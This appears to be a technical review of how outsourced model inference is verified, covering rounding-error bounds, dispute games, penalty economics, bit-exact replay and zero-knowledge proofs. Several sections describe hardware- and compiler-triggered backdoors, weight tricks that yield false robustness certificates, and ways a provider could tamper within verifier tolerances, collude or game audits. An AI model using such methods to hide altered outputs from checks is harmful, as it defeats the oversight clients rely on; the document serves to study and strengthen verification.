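| What changes the behavior | Where the altered behavior appeared | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
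| Precision | In 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | None of the 8 | 10 of 10 |

With PyTorch on a GPU, the easiest version misclassified almost every input in batches of one but worked normally in batches of ten. A provider's ordinary batching could therefore turn the misclassification on or off unintentionally.

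The last row is weaker evidence of practical danger, because no tested environment added the numbers in an order that triggered the change. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it, since it is hard to list every order a complex system might use.

The misses come from how the verifiers handle rounding. Many of them use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and rounds the ends of the range outward. For (1 + 1) + 2^53, every step is exact, so the range contains only 2^53 + 2. It excludes 2^53, which another machine can produce by rounding correctly but adding in a different order. A verifier can cover every order by finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but Szász and colleagues suspect that this is computationally infeasible in general. If the deployed machine always uses one known order, the verifier can follow that order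 and get a sound range, but Szász and colleagues did not build such a verifier.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

A bound that holds for every order avoids the search. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, a preprint first posted in March, uses one to repair a fast kind of robustness certificate. The *margin* M(x) is the gap between the winning score and a competing score on input x. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. In exact arithmetic, no change of size up to ε can reverse the decision if

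M(x) > Lε for every competing class.

L is usually an overestimate, which gives such certificates some margin for rounding error. Murray found that this margin can be too small, even when the certifier is a formally verified program that computes in exact arithmetic. On three image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, he found certified inputs whose class changed within distances of about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6. In 16-bit floating point, the distances were between 4 × 10^-4 and 9 × 10^-3. At the distances normally used to test these models (0.141 to 0.3), his search found no false certificate for an ordinary test image in 32-bit arithmetic.

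That changed when the adversary could choose the weights. Murray added a constant of one million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and canceled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the scores almost unchanged. In floating point, canceling the large numbers leaves rounding errors, which were about a million times larger than before. The altered digit classifier still had 98.33% accuracy, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two models, the search found 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

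To repair the certificate, write M̂ for the margin that the machine computes. Let E be a limit on the difference between M̂ and M at x, and E′ a limit on that difference anywhere within distance ε. For any changed input x′ within that distance,

M̂(x′) ≥ M(x′) − E′ ≥ M(x) − Lε − E′ ≥ M̂(x) − E − Lε − E′.

The decision therefore stays the same if M̂(x) > Lε + E + E′. The condition has two rounding terms because the Lipschitz limit applies only to exact arithmetic, so the proof has to convert the computed margin to the exact one and back. Suppose the computed margin is 1, L is 2 and ε is 0.3. The exact test, which omits E and E′, passes with 0.4 to spare. The new test also passes if E and E′ are each 10^-6, but it fails if the weights make both terms a million times larger.

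Murray computes the two limits layer by layer. The certificate is sound under these conditions:

- The hardware rounds every operation to the nearest value under the IEEE 754 rules.
- No number overflows for any input within distance ε.
- The activation functions introduce no rounding, which is true of the common function max(0, x) but not of exponentials.
- L is valid for every input within distance ε.

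The new certifier rejected every counterexample he had found. It certified nothing on the altered models at the standard distances. On the ordinary digit classifier, the share of certified images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, although measurements from a 64-bit run raised it to 32.95%.

The method certified no inputs in 16-bit floating point. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 model sums 3,072 products, and the format's unit roundoff is 2^-11. Multiplying these two numbers gives nu = 1.5, which makes the error limit too large to be useful. Murray expects that modeling the 32-bit running totals many GPUs keep would make certificates possible at low precision, but he leaves that to future work, along with fused and hardware-specific kernels.

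### Inputs and weights that separate real machines

A client who chooses the input can exploit rounding without changing the model. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) constructed "Chimera examples", inputs that the same network classifies differently depending on whether it runs on Intel's, Nvidia's or Apple's mathematical library. These inputs can consist entirely of whole numbers, as ordinary image files do, so an attacker does not need unusual floating-point values.

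Their defense adds a small amount of noise, generated from a secret key, to each input. An attacker without the key cannot predict exactly which side of a decision boundary the input will fall on. *Even the smallest number can make a big difference*, an article from the team's research institute, BIFOLD, reports significantly fewer misclassifications without harm to the model's overall performance, but claims only that the defense makes attacks harder.

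If an inference check uses keyed noise, the verifier must know the noise to recompute the answer, and a provider that chooses its own key could try several keys until a near-tie goes the way it wants. Drawing the key after the client has submitted the input, from a source the provider cannot influence, would prevent both parties from planning around the noise.

Three of the same researchers and a new co-author later built the effect into model weights (Möller, Imgrund et al., 2026, *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, preprint). They altered three kinds of image classifier so that one chosen image received different labels on two GPU types. They first adjusted the weights to create a near-tie between labels for that image, then searched for small weight changes or reorderings that broke the near-tie differently on each GPU. The models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

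Across five GPU configurations in 32-bit arithmetic, the method succeeded in 94–100% of attempts on average, except for one pair of configurations that produced bit-identical results for one of the networks, which left no difference to exploit. It worked at least as well in 16-bit formats. The 32-bit result is consistent with Jin and colleagues' earlier finding that 32-bit arithmetic leaves tampering providers little room, because they tested a model whose decisions were not designed to be fragile. Here, the author had already placed the image at a near-tie, where even a tiny difference is enough to change the decision.

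Möller and colleagues also tested several defenses:

- Small input noise had little effect up to about 1,000 times the gap between neighboring floating-point numbers. Success fell quickly with more noise.
- Changing the batch size removed the effect in some cases and left others almost untouched.
- Running the 32-bit models in mixed precision left success rates of about 10–25%.
- One step of further training on clean data left between 0% and 6%, depending on the model.

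Further training worked best, but it changes the weights, so it requires a new commitment. A client who checks a closed model cannot train it further. The attack also became ineffective when it targeted more than four images in one model.

Software can trigger hidden behavior in a model, as hardware can. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models that behave normally until a compiler, which translates a network into faster code, changes their floating-point results. An auditor who tests only the uncompiled model would miss the change. Most of the detailed experiments use image classifiers, but *How Floating-Point Rounding Lets a Model Tell Which Chip It's On* (2026), a podcast, discusses a June 2026 paper that applies the idea to language models.

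### What carries over to inference checks?

Only the rounding bound carries over from this argument. Murray's bound on a sum holds whatever order a machine adds the terms in, and so do the formula bounds in TAO. But a robustness certifier uses such a bound to withhold a certificate when rounding could change the decision, while an inference verifier uses it to accept a result when rounding could explain the discrepancy. A model that makes rounding errors large therefore loses its robustness certificate but gets wider tolerances in an inference check.

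Suppose a committed model contains the sum 2^53 + 1 + 1 − 2^53. A provider passes the local check whether its machine gets 0 or 2, and every later operator then passes too. Tightening the bound cannot help, because a valid bound has to accept every honest result. A verifier that reruns the whole model on another machine may get the other answer, but would then find no operator that fails its check.

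A provider that knows about the hidden sum can choose the model's answer by choosing which machine to run it on. It may not need the second machine, since the bound would also accept that machine's result if the provider simply reported it. The forum post *how a bug of ai hardware may become a feature for ai* reports that ordinary differences between types of hardware mask a change in the order of addition, so a verifier using different hardware could not tell which order the provider had used. On identical hardware with identical settings, the results matched bit for bit, so any numerical change was detectable.

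Large constants that cancel would also help a provider tamper, because they widen the error bound. TAO makes it hard for a provider to widen a formula bound by steering earlier steps, but that protection fails if the committed weights produce the large numbers. For example, if an output score adds 128 products, each about 100,000 in size, before canceling them, the worst-case bound in 32-bit arithmetic is about 100. A permitted change of 100 points would be enough to alter most decisions. Calibrated thresholds would probably grow as well, since they are based on measured rounding differences, which would be larger.

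An auditor with the weights could look for such constants, or for operators whose bounds are far wider than those of similar operators. Looking for single large weights is not enough, because the model's author can spread a large factor over several layers. This inspection would also miss the near-ties that Möller and colleagues created, which don't require large numbers.

Murray's inequality suggests another check. If ε is zero, only one input matters and E′ equals E, so the condition becomes

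M̂(x) > 2E.

When it holds, every machine that meets the conditions gives the same class for that input. A verifier could run this test alongside the usual check and mark answers that fail it as machine-dependent. The test would catch both a planted near-tie, which makes the margin small, and a planted cancellation, which makes E large. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) similarly finds that the order of addition cannot change the class of an input far enough from the decision boundary.

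For large language models, the obstacle is computing a useful error bound E. Murray's theorem does not cover their softmax and normalization steps, and Song found that worst-case limits can become enormous when carried through many layers. The test would also fail on near-ties that occur in honest models, so a failure would not show that the author had planted anything.

None of these papers tests its altered models or inputs against a scheme for verifying inference, and TAO's attack study did not let the adversary change the weights. The conclusions about inference checks are therefore inferred from how the bounds work and have not been tested directly. Möller and colleagues have published the code for their hardware-triggered models, so a first experiment could run those classifiers through TAO on two GPU types and record whether any operator fails its check when the two GPUs produce different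 labels.

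## Do challenges and penalties deter what the bound allows?

A check that misses most cheating can still keep a provider honest if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. TAO relies on this by requiring providers and challengers to put down deposits, and whoever loses a dispute forfeits money.

### How a dispute runs

Yao and colleagues set out TAO's dispute game in the following steps.

1. The provider runs the model and posts a hash that covers the model, the input, the output, and its declared hardware and software. This opens a challenge window. If nobody objects before it closes, the coordinator, which keeps the records and holds the deposits, pays the provider and the result becomes final.
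2. A challenger reruns the model. If its output differs from the provider's by more than the calibrated thresholds allow, it can open a dispute, and the coordinator freezes the provider's deposit.
3. The provider cuts the graph into consecutive slices and commits to the values that enter and leave each one. The challenger recomputes them and names the first slice whose output exceeds the thresholds. It thereby accepts everything before that slice, including the slice's inputs.
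4. The parties repeat step 3 on the named slice until one operator remains. A party that misses a deadline loses the round.
5. The challenger chooses the final test. Either the provider must prove that its output lies within the formula bound, or committee members recompute the operator and vote on whether the output meets the calibrated thresholds.

With two slices per round, disputes over the four models tested took 11 to 13 rounds. The challenger's computation was equivalent to 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes (complete runs of the model). If a challenger recomputes the first half of whatever remains in each round, its work is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, or just under one pass. The measured range is wider because some halves contain operators that need more computation. These figures exclude the rerun that revealed the discrepancy, which adds another pass.

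### What can fail at each stage

If nobody reruns the model, even a result far outside every bound becomes final. So in addition to relying on volunteers, TAO has the coordinator send a random sample of jobs to an audit, which users pay for through their fees.

The choice of final test matters because, for language models, the formula bound is much looser than the calibrated thresholds. Yao and colleagues tell challengers to request the formula test only when the output exceeds the formula bound, and otherwise to call the committee. A careless or colluding challenger can request the formula test anyway. An output that exceeds the calibrated thresholds but not the formula bound then passes, and under the detailed rules the coordinator accepts it. The protocol's overview instead describes a committee vote whenever the formula test is inconclusive. The coordinator could close this loophole by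 sending every output that passes the formula test to the committee.

Even if most potential committee members are honest, the committee can have a dishonest majority, which can clear a cheat or convict an honest provider. If 30% of potential members are dishonest and the coordinator draws at random, dishonest members have a majority in about 16% of five-member committees and 2.6% of 21-member committees. *EigenAI* suggests requiring two-thirds agreement, weighted by deposits. This makes a wrong verdict harder to obtain, but it lets a dishonest group with more than a third of the votes block a correct one.

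### How large must the penalty be?

Let R be the payment for a job, C the cost of computing it honestly and C′ the cost of a cheaper substitute. Let S be the penalty, d the chance that the coordinator penalizes a cheated job, and f the chance that it penalizes an honest one. The expected payoffs are

honest work: R − C − fS

cheap cheating: R − C′ − dS.

Honesty pays better when

S > (C − C′)/(d − f), provided that d > f.

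Suppose a provider saves 60% of a job's price by substituting a smaller model, and the coordinator detects the substitution 5% of the time. If the coordinator never penalizes honest jobs, the penalty must exceed 0.6/0.05, or 12 times the job's price, to deter substitution. If it penalizes 1% of honest jobs, the penalty must exceed 15 times the price, and at 4% it must exceed 60 times. At 5%, no penalty works, because honest and dishonest providers pay it equally often.

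The rate f applies to all honest jobs, not only the checked ones. If the coordinator checks 5% of jobs and wrongly convicts 1% of the honest ones it checks, f is 0.05% and the required penalty is only about 12.1 job prices. But if f is 1% and the penalty is 15 job prices, an honest provider loses an average of 0.15 job prices per job, which could be most of its profit.

The detection rate depends on how much of the work is bad. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which concerns outsourced fine-tuning, considers an auditor who samples 10 of 200 items. If a cheater who is caught also loses the gain from cheating, the penalty must exceed 19 times that gain when one item is bad and 1.45 times when ten are bad. In an example from *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a check of a 70-billion-parameter model finds a single invalid piece with probability 3/161, so the penalty must exceed 53.7 times the gain if auditors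 check every job and 537 times if they check one in ten. These are calculations, and the experiments in *ReplayAudit* did not measure whether penalties deter anyone.

A provider may also get part of its penalty back. TAO gives a share of the penalty to the winning challenger, which may be a second account the provider owns. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, show that a cheating provider who expects an honest challenge does better by also challenging itself. If the winner's share is half and the second account wins, a penalty of 12 times the job's price costs the provider only six times that price. If the provider also controls the order in which challenges count, its account always wins, and honest challengers lose what they spent on checking. Lee and colleagues find that it is easier to make honest challenges profitable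 while still punishing the provider if the protocol divides part of the penalty equally among all valid challengers and destroys the rest. The divided part must still cover all the challengers' costs.

### One deposit for many jobs

The penalty condition applies to each job separately. Suppose a provider backs all its work with one deposit equal to the price of 15 jobs and cheats on 100 jobs before the first dispute ends. It saves the price of 60 jobs but can lose only the price of 15. The deposit therefore has to cover the likely penalties on all open jobs combined.

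Deterrence can also weaken over time if each penalty takes only a fraction of the deposit. With a deposit of 100 and a penalty rate of 20%, the first conviction costs 20 and the next only 16, but the saving from cheating stays the same. In the preprint *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) calculate that a provider can gain by cheating repeatedly even when the expected penalty on the first job matches the saving. They estimate the gain at 1.5–8% of honest earnings for three existing protocols, including EigenAI and VeriLLM.

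In one example, where 1% of jobs are audited and the penalty rate is 20%, raising the expected penalty by about 4% meets the minimum condition. The required increase grows without limit as providers become more likely to stay in business. Taking the whole deposit after one conviction removes this problem but makes a false accusation far more expensive for an honest provider.

### Tampering for an outside gain

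Yao and colleagues give targeted tampering the payoff R − C″, where C″ is the cost of computing the answer and finding a harmful deviation that passes. Their argument that such tampering costs far more than the job fee leaves out any gain from the changed answer itself. If that gain is B, undetected tampering beats honest work when

R − C″ + B > R − C, or B > C″ − C.

False accusations don't affect the choice between attacking and working honestly, because an alteration that every test accepts is no more likely to bring a penalty than honest work. The fee R doesn't affect the choice either, so an attack can be profitable even if it costs many times the fee. At two dollars per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs a tenth of a cent. An attack at 1,000 times that price costs one dollar, and a changed loan decision or product recommendation could easily be worth more.

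The argument that tampering is too expensive also lacks a direct measurement. TAO's attack study reports how often attacks succeeded and how far they moved the scores, but not what they cost. When two tokens are nearly tied, the provider can choose the one it prefers, so C″ is almost equal to C and even a small gain makes tampering profitable.

If the tests lead to a penalty for tampering with probability q, the condition becomes

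B > C″ − C + (q − f)S.

A deviation that every test accepts fails no more often than an honest answer (q = f), so even an enormous penalty does not deter it. More audits do not help either, because no number of them can tell altered answers from honest ones when both fail equally often. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calculates that about 3,000 random audits have a 95% chance of catching a provider who cheats on a tenth of requests, even if each audit detects only 1% of cheated answers, but that calculation assumes no false alarms.

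A tighter or better-placed check can raise q. A protocol can also reduce the expected gain by assigning jobs to providers at random, because a provider who wants to change a particular client's answer then cannot count on receiving that client's request.

### Verifiers who approve without computing

Successful deterrence weakens the incentive to check. If penalties stop providers from cheating, a verifier who reruns the model spends money and finds nothing, so approving every result without checking is more profitable. Once verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again. This cycle is called the *verifier's dilemma*. *It Takes Two* (2024) states as a theorem that no incentive scheme of the kind it studies has a stable outcome in which provider and verifier both always act honestly. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves for its own scheme that approving without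 checking is the verifier's best choice once cheating is rare enough.

The same problem affects TAO's volunteers. Suppose a rerun costs 0.8 job prices and a successful challenger receives 7.5, half of a penalty of 15. Even if disputes cost nothing, a volunteer profits from checking random jobs only if more than 0.8/7.5, or about 11%, of jobs are fraudulent. Yao and colleagues show that a challenge is profitable when the provider is guilty, but a volunteer does not know that before paying for the rerun. Suppose also that audits detect 2% of fraudulent jobs and volunteers detect another 3%. If the volunteers leave, the required penalty rises from 12 job prices to 30.

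In a TAO audit, each committee member receives a fee if the committee clears the provider. A member who expects that verdict can vote for it without doing the computation and keep the whole fee. If the committee convicts the provider, its members share part of the penalty. When each member's share is worth more than the fee, a colluding committee has a reason to convict an honest provider.

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposed a game of challenges, with penalties and rewards, to solve the dilemma for the Ethereum blockchain. Another remedy is to plant errors for verifiers to find. According to *It Takes Two*, this works against lazy verifiers as long as the expected reward covers the cost of checking.

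### VeriLLM's commit, sample and check

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires verifiers to show evidence that they have done the computation. Each verifier recomputes its share of the model's layers over the finished text and posts a Merkle root of its results. It receives the provider's values only after posting the root, then compares them with its own and commits to a verdict. A random function whose output anyone can check then selects positions in the results, and the verifier must reveal its values there and prove that they match its root. To support a verdict of acceptance, enough of the revealed values must agree with the provider's within a tolerance.

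A verifier who skipped the work has to guess the results. If a guess falls within the tolerance a quarter of the time, ten guesses will all fall within it about once in a million tries.

The check is also fast, because a model can process finished text in parallel. Wang and colleagues put the overhead at about 1% of inference, although their timing breakdown gives 33 milliseconds for recomputation and 1,278 for inference, or 2.6%. This makes it practical to check every job. In their tests, the check detected 99.85% of attacks, including quantization, at the chosen thresholds and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. If those rates applied to every job, the penalty condition above would require only about 0.61 times the price of a job.

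The remedy assumes that a lazy verifier cannot obtain the provider's values before committing to its own. But a cheating provider has an incentive to send them, and copied values match exactly at every sampled position. Several verifiers could also share one computation. Random assignment makes this collusion harder to arrange, but sampling cannot detect it.

VeriLLM therefore still needs honest verifiers. Its security analysis assumes that they form a majority of the whole pool, and its discussion of limitations adds that each job needs at least one. An outnumbered honest verifier can submit a cryptographic proof of the error.

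The rules also have to protect a verifier who catches a provider cheating, since its values will differ from the provider's. As one summary describes the protocol, it penalizes any verifier whose sampled values differ, which would include this one. The detailed rules avoid this by comparing verifiers with each other when they reject a result.

A small committee can still have a dishonest majority, so a rejected provider can pay for a second, larger one. In the example payoffs, a provider receives 6 if it wins this appeal, loses 10 if the appeal fails, and loses 2 if it does not appeal. If p is the chance of winning, appealing is worthwhile when

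6p − 10(1 − p) > −2, or p > 1/2.

An honest provider should therefore appeal and a dishonest one should not, as long as the larger committee is usually right. Wang and colleagues prove a formula under which the committee needs about 26 verifiers to be right 99% of the time if 80% of the pool is honest, and about 230 if 60% is.

That proof assumes that honest verifiers always do the computation and that any cheat produces a result at least three times as far from the true value as honest noise normally reaches. It does not cover tampering within the tolerance, and the acceptance rule leaves more room for tampering than the noise limit alone would. The rule links any two verifiers whose results differ by at most twice the noise limit, takes the linked group that contains a majority, and accepts a provider whose result is within that same distance of at least one member.

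Suppose the true value is 0, the noise limit is 1, and three honest verifiers report 0, 0.5 and 1. Two colluding verifiers report 3 and 5. Each result is within 2 of the next, so all five form one group, and a provider who reports 7 passes despite the honest majority. The proof uses a stricter condition, which requires the provider's result to be within 2 of the results from more than half the verifiers. Under that condition, no result more than 3 from the true value could pass in this example.

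## Do exact proofs and bit-exact replay remove the problem?

If the verifier tolerates no difference at all, a provider has no error margin to exploit. The verifier can test for exact equality by reproducing the provider's rounding bit for bit, or by demanding a cryptographic proof about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. The first method works only if the provider's record of how it ran the model is complete, and the second works only if the equations in the proof describe the right model.

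### Replaying the rounding

Apart from the few kernels that add numbers in order of arrival, a GPU repeats its own rounding errors exactly as long as nothing about the run changes. Cankaya therefore has the provider record:

- the exact GPU model
- the weights, in the number format the service uses
- how the provider divides the model among several GPUs, both for reading prompts and for generating text
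- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every forward pass

Only the batch size changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one integer per pass. A server that mixes prompt reading and text generation in one pass must also record each sequence's phase and length. The verifier also needs the sampling settings.

Cankaya's tests show how specific the record has to be. Seven GPU products each ran the same prompt ten times through Qwen2.5-7B, and each reproduced its own results exactly. Results also matched between two versions of the A100, and among two versions of the H100 and the H200. The A40's results did not match the A100's, although Nvidia sells both under the name Ampere. On the A100, upgrading Nvidia's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, but upgrading from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1–5%. Changing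 the number of other sequences in a batch often changed the results, but changing their content never did.

A verifier may not own the same GPUs, so Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts their results. The A100's matrix circuits add eight products at a time to a running total. They line up all nine numbers with the largest and cut off any bits outside a 26-bit window. The program reproduces these steps using integer arithmetic, in the order in which the GPU's software supplies the products. Nvidia's circuits only approximate exponentials and square roots, so Cankaya recorded the hardware's output for every possible input.

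He tested the program on Qwen3-4B. It matched every value in the feed-forward blocks (the parts of the network between attention steps) on the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. It also matched all 71 million values in an attention block at 4,000 tokens. His tables report attention and full-model results only for the A100, so the evidence for the other three GPUs covers only part of the calculation.

Those matches are with CUTLASS, a kernel library whose code is public. PyTorch normally uses Nvidia's closed library, cuBLAS, which chooses kernels by matrix shape in no obvious pattern, so Cankaya catalogs its choices for each GPU type in advance. On the H100, with a 100-token prompt, cuBLAS chose a proprietary kernel that the program does not model, and 37.9% of the values from one matrix product differed. In such a case, a verifier with no tolerance would have to reject an honest provider's work or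 find an H100.

Exact replay can detect changes that an approximate comparison misses. Cankaya also replayed runs on a different GPU generation without correcting for the hardware. Changing the quantization format produced a difference more than 20 times the normal difference between the two GPUs, but the effect of changing the batch size could not be distinguished from that normal difference. Unexplained rounding differences can therefore hide undeclared activity. Even an exact match does not confirm every item in the record, because different settings sometimes produce the same bits. For example, batch size did not affect how the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

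Near-ties between scores also stop being a problem, since the verifier obtains the provider's scores to the last bit. A provider can still influence the answer by choosing which machine to use if the model's weights make the answer depend on rounding.

### Making every machine round alike

A provider can use software that fixes the order of addition instead of recording it. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that give the same result at any batch size, and Cankaya estimates that they reduce throughput by about 20%. He also reports that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the batch-independent kernels of its V4 models. Verde, a dispute protocol from the company Gensyn, uses *reproducible operators*, which fix the order of floating-point operations so that different GPUs return identical bits. A dispute can then end with an equality test on one operator.

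Bit-exact agreement is harder to achieve across GPU generations than across batch sizes. A GPU's matrix circuits add numbers in an order that is fixed in hardware and differs between generations. An operator meant to give the same bits everywhere therefore cannot simply use those circuits, although they provide much of a GPU's speed.

With batch-independent kernels, the verifier no longer needs to know the batch size, but it also cannot infer the batch size from the results. Cankaya suggests that a verifier who needs to check the batch size could require kernels whose rounding depends on it.

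### What the equations leave open

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the provider first converts the floating-point model into an integer one and expresses each step as equations. *Seal, Then Sample* separates the requirement that the equations describe the intended model (the encoding) from the requirement that the proof system stop anyone from proving false equations (soundness). If either fails, a provider can get a wrong answer accepted. Tests on honest runs do not establish that either requirement is met, because they do not include attempts to satisfy the equations with false values.

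The prototype in *Seal, Then Sample* shows how encoding a computation as equations can reintroduce a tolerance. Language models repeatedly normalize lists of numbers, which means scaling them to a standard size. The prototype's equations require only that the error in the normalized values' size stays within a bound, so they do not fix those values exactly.

A simplified example is scaling the pair (3, 4) so that the squares of the two numbers add up to 1. The exact result is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the equations require the two numbers to be in the right proportion and their squares to add up to 1, within 0.03. Then (0.606, 0.808) also passes, because its squares add up to 1.0201. The proof shows that the equations hold exactly as written, but they include an error bound, so the provider can choose any value within it.

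*Seal, Then Sample* leaves open whether every permitted value leads to the same tokens. Proving every part of the network would not answer this, because errors permitted in separate layers can combine. Lookup tables such as those in NanoZK may be inaccurate, but they do not create this kind of slack because they permit only one output for each input.

### When 20 and 3 are the same number

The equations' second weakness is that they can be true in a proof system but false for ordinary whole numbers. Proof systems calculate *modulo* a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. If p is 17, then 20 and 3 are the same number, because 20 = 17 + 3.

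Suppose a proof uses arithmetic modulo 17, and one step halves 6 and rounds down. The provider supplies the answer c, and the proof shows that the remainder 6 − 2c equals 0 or 1 modulo 17. The correct answer, 3, leaves 0. But 11 leaves −16, which equals 1 modulo 17, so a provider could report 11 as half of 6. Requiring c to be between 0 and 7 prevents this, because the remainder must then be 0 or 1. It lies between −8 and 6, where no other number equals 0 or 1 modulo 17.

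Solberg (2026) warns in *Sable*, a preprint from MoonMath.ai, that a relation of this kind lets a prover change the computation and still pass. Sable's prime is 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or about 2.1 billion. Such a small prime makes proofs fast but leaves little room for large sums. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about half a billion, and the total in a softmax can reach about a billion.

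Sable therefore adds range checks to every step so that the two sides of an equation can never differ by p or more. Two numbers that agree modulo p differ by a multiple of p, so if they differ by less than p, they are equal. Solberg proves that this bound holds for every equation in the system. A second result shows that, for valid inputs, exactly one output satisfies each step's equations. The normalization in *Seal, Then Sample* has no guarantee of a unique output.

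One of these checks is easy to miss. Sable's normalization adds up the squares in a row, adds 1, and records the result as a 16-bit number and a scale. If the result is 130,050, multiplying it by 2^14 gives 2,130,739,200, which is p + 32,767. Without another check, a provider could record the row as 32,767 with the wrong scale, making its size appear more than 32,000 times too small. Sable rejects this because it allows such a multiplication only for results below 65,536. In another step, a random search during development found false values that passed, so Solberg added the missing check and a test that tries to forge the same values.

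Counts can also wrap around. Sable checks many of its values by counting how often they occur in a table. Modulo 17, for example, seventeen copies of an invalid value count as zero. A proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so Sable counts them in groups of at most 2^30, about half of p.

These results remove the tolerance from Sable's equations if the proofs are correct and the software implements them. Solberg lists a machine-checked proof as future work. FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, already has machine-checked proofs of its protocol, according to Solberg. Its programs have only been tested.

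### The model in the proof and the model on sale

An exact proof binds the provider to the integer model, which can differ considerably from the original. The first integer version of TinyLlama in *Seal, Then Sample* kept only 12 bits between layers and produced nonsense, yet an exact proof of that output would still have been valid. In a short test, its next token matched the original's 16% of the time when both models were given the same preceding text. Keeping about 24 bits raised agreement to about 90% on the same test.

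Larger tests give similar figures for different systems. The repaired TinyLlama agreed with its floating-point original at 84.8–84.9% of 334,705 positions in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and had about 8.5% higher perplexity. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed at 86.3% of positions and had 8.3% higher perplexity. Solberg quotes disagreement rates of 6.8% and 9.4% for FlashProve on two sets of text. Honest floating-point runs agreed on more than 98% of tokens in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. The tests differ, but converting a model to integer arithmetic appears to change many more tokens than the rounding differences it eliminates do.

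If positions were independent, 86.3% agreement would put the first different token at about the seventh position on average. In *Seal, Then Sample*, about a third of 16 eight-token continuations matched completely. Different text is not necessarily worse. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

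Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, give this distance a general definition. If M is the original model and M_Q the integer one, the *fidelity error* is the average of

d(M(x), M_Q(x))

over typical inputs x. The measure d can compare internal values, the probabilities of the next token, or scores on a task. Across nine language models, fidelity suffered more from storing intermediate values in fewer bits than from storing weights in fewer bits. In several large models, much of the loss came from the lookup table for the inverse square root used in normalization. Making only that table more precise restored nearly all the lost quality. Yoon and colleagues also found that using fewer bits does not reduce proving time in proportion, so a less faithful model may save little.

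Their accuracy tests leave some operations in floating point, including attention scores and the selection of experts, so the measured error doesn't include any loss from those operations. The average fidelity error can also be small even if the answers to a few inputs differ greatly, and a dishonest model owner could choose those inputs.

A dishonest owner who knows the audit data in advance could also construct training data that makes the model behave well only on the audit. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied this attack on cryptographic certificates that a hidden model is accurate or fair, in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. In one experiment, the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source. Six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography is not technically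 broken, since each proof correctly describes the audit.

A fidelity score could have the same weakness, because WikiText-2 is public and the owner of a closed model could tune the integer version to agree with the original on that text. Luck and colleagues propose testing on fresh data independent of the model and its training data. In practice, this means the owner commits to the model before seeing the data. For an open model, anyone can also repeat the conversion and test the result.

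Other proofs about integer models have a similar limit. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer of a hidden network with up to 2.9 million parameters. They first convert the network's numbers to integers, so the certificate covers a floating-point version only if someone also bounds the difference between it and the integer version.

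### Serving one model and proving another

A provider might prefer to answer clients with the fast floating-point model and prove the answers later with the integer model. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a proof of the integer run is not evidence that the floating-point run took place. An honest provider would also have trouble proving its answers, because if one token in seven differs between the two models, the integer model would not have produced most of those answers.

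The verifier could accept any token that the integer model ranks close to its first choice, but this reintroduces a tolerance, which must be wide enough to cover the differences between two models. Solberg reports that FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored answer by a looser standard than requiring the highest score.

Sable avoids this by having the provider serve the integer model directly. On Solberg's GPU, that took 1.86 seconds for a 4,096-token job, including 16 generated tokens, compared with about 1.1 seconds for an ordinary 8-bit service. The integer model must then run identically every time. In *Seal, Then Sample*, four of 20 repeated runs on a GPU produced different tokens, which the paper attributes to floating-point operations left in the software.

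### What each route costs and leaves to trust

The table compares the four routes. The cost of replay is an estimate, and the other figures come from the developers themselves.

| Route | Cost | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay by emulation (Cankaya) | At least 30 processors to check 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day | Access to the weights, a complete record and a correct emulator |
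| Reproducible operators | From minimal overhead to about 20% of throughput for batch independence, plus a rerun | Access to the weights and identical behavior on all permitted hardware |
| Proofs of selected parts (*Seal, Then Sample*) | For a 70-billion-parameter model, 13.5 hours of integer inference, then 21 minutes to prove 5 of 163 parts | The encoding, secure setup parameters and an unpredictable selection |
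| Proof of the whole run (Solberg) | For a 32-billion-parameter model, 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, about 50 times the inference time | The encoding, the software and an authentic description of the integer model |

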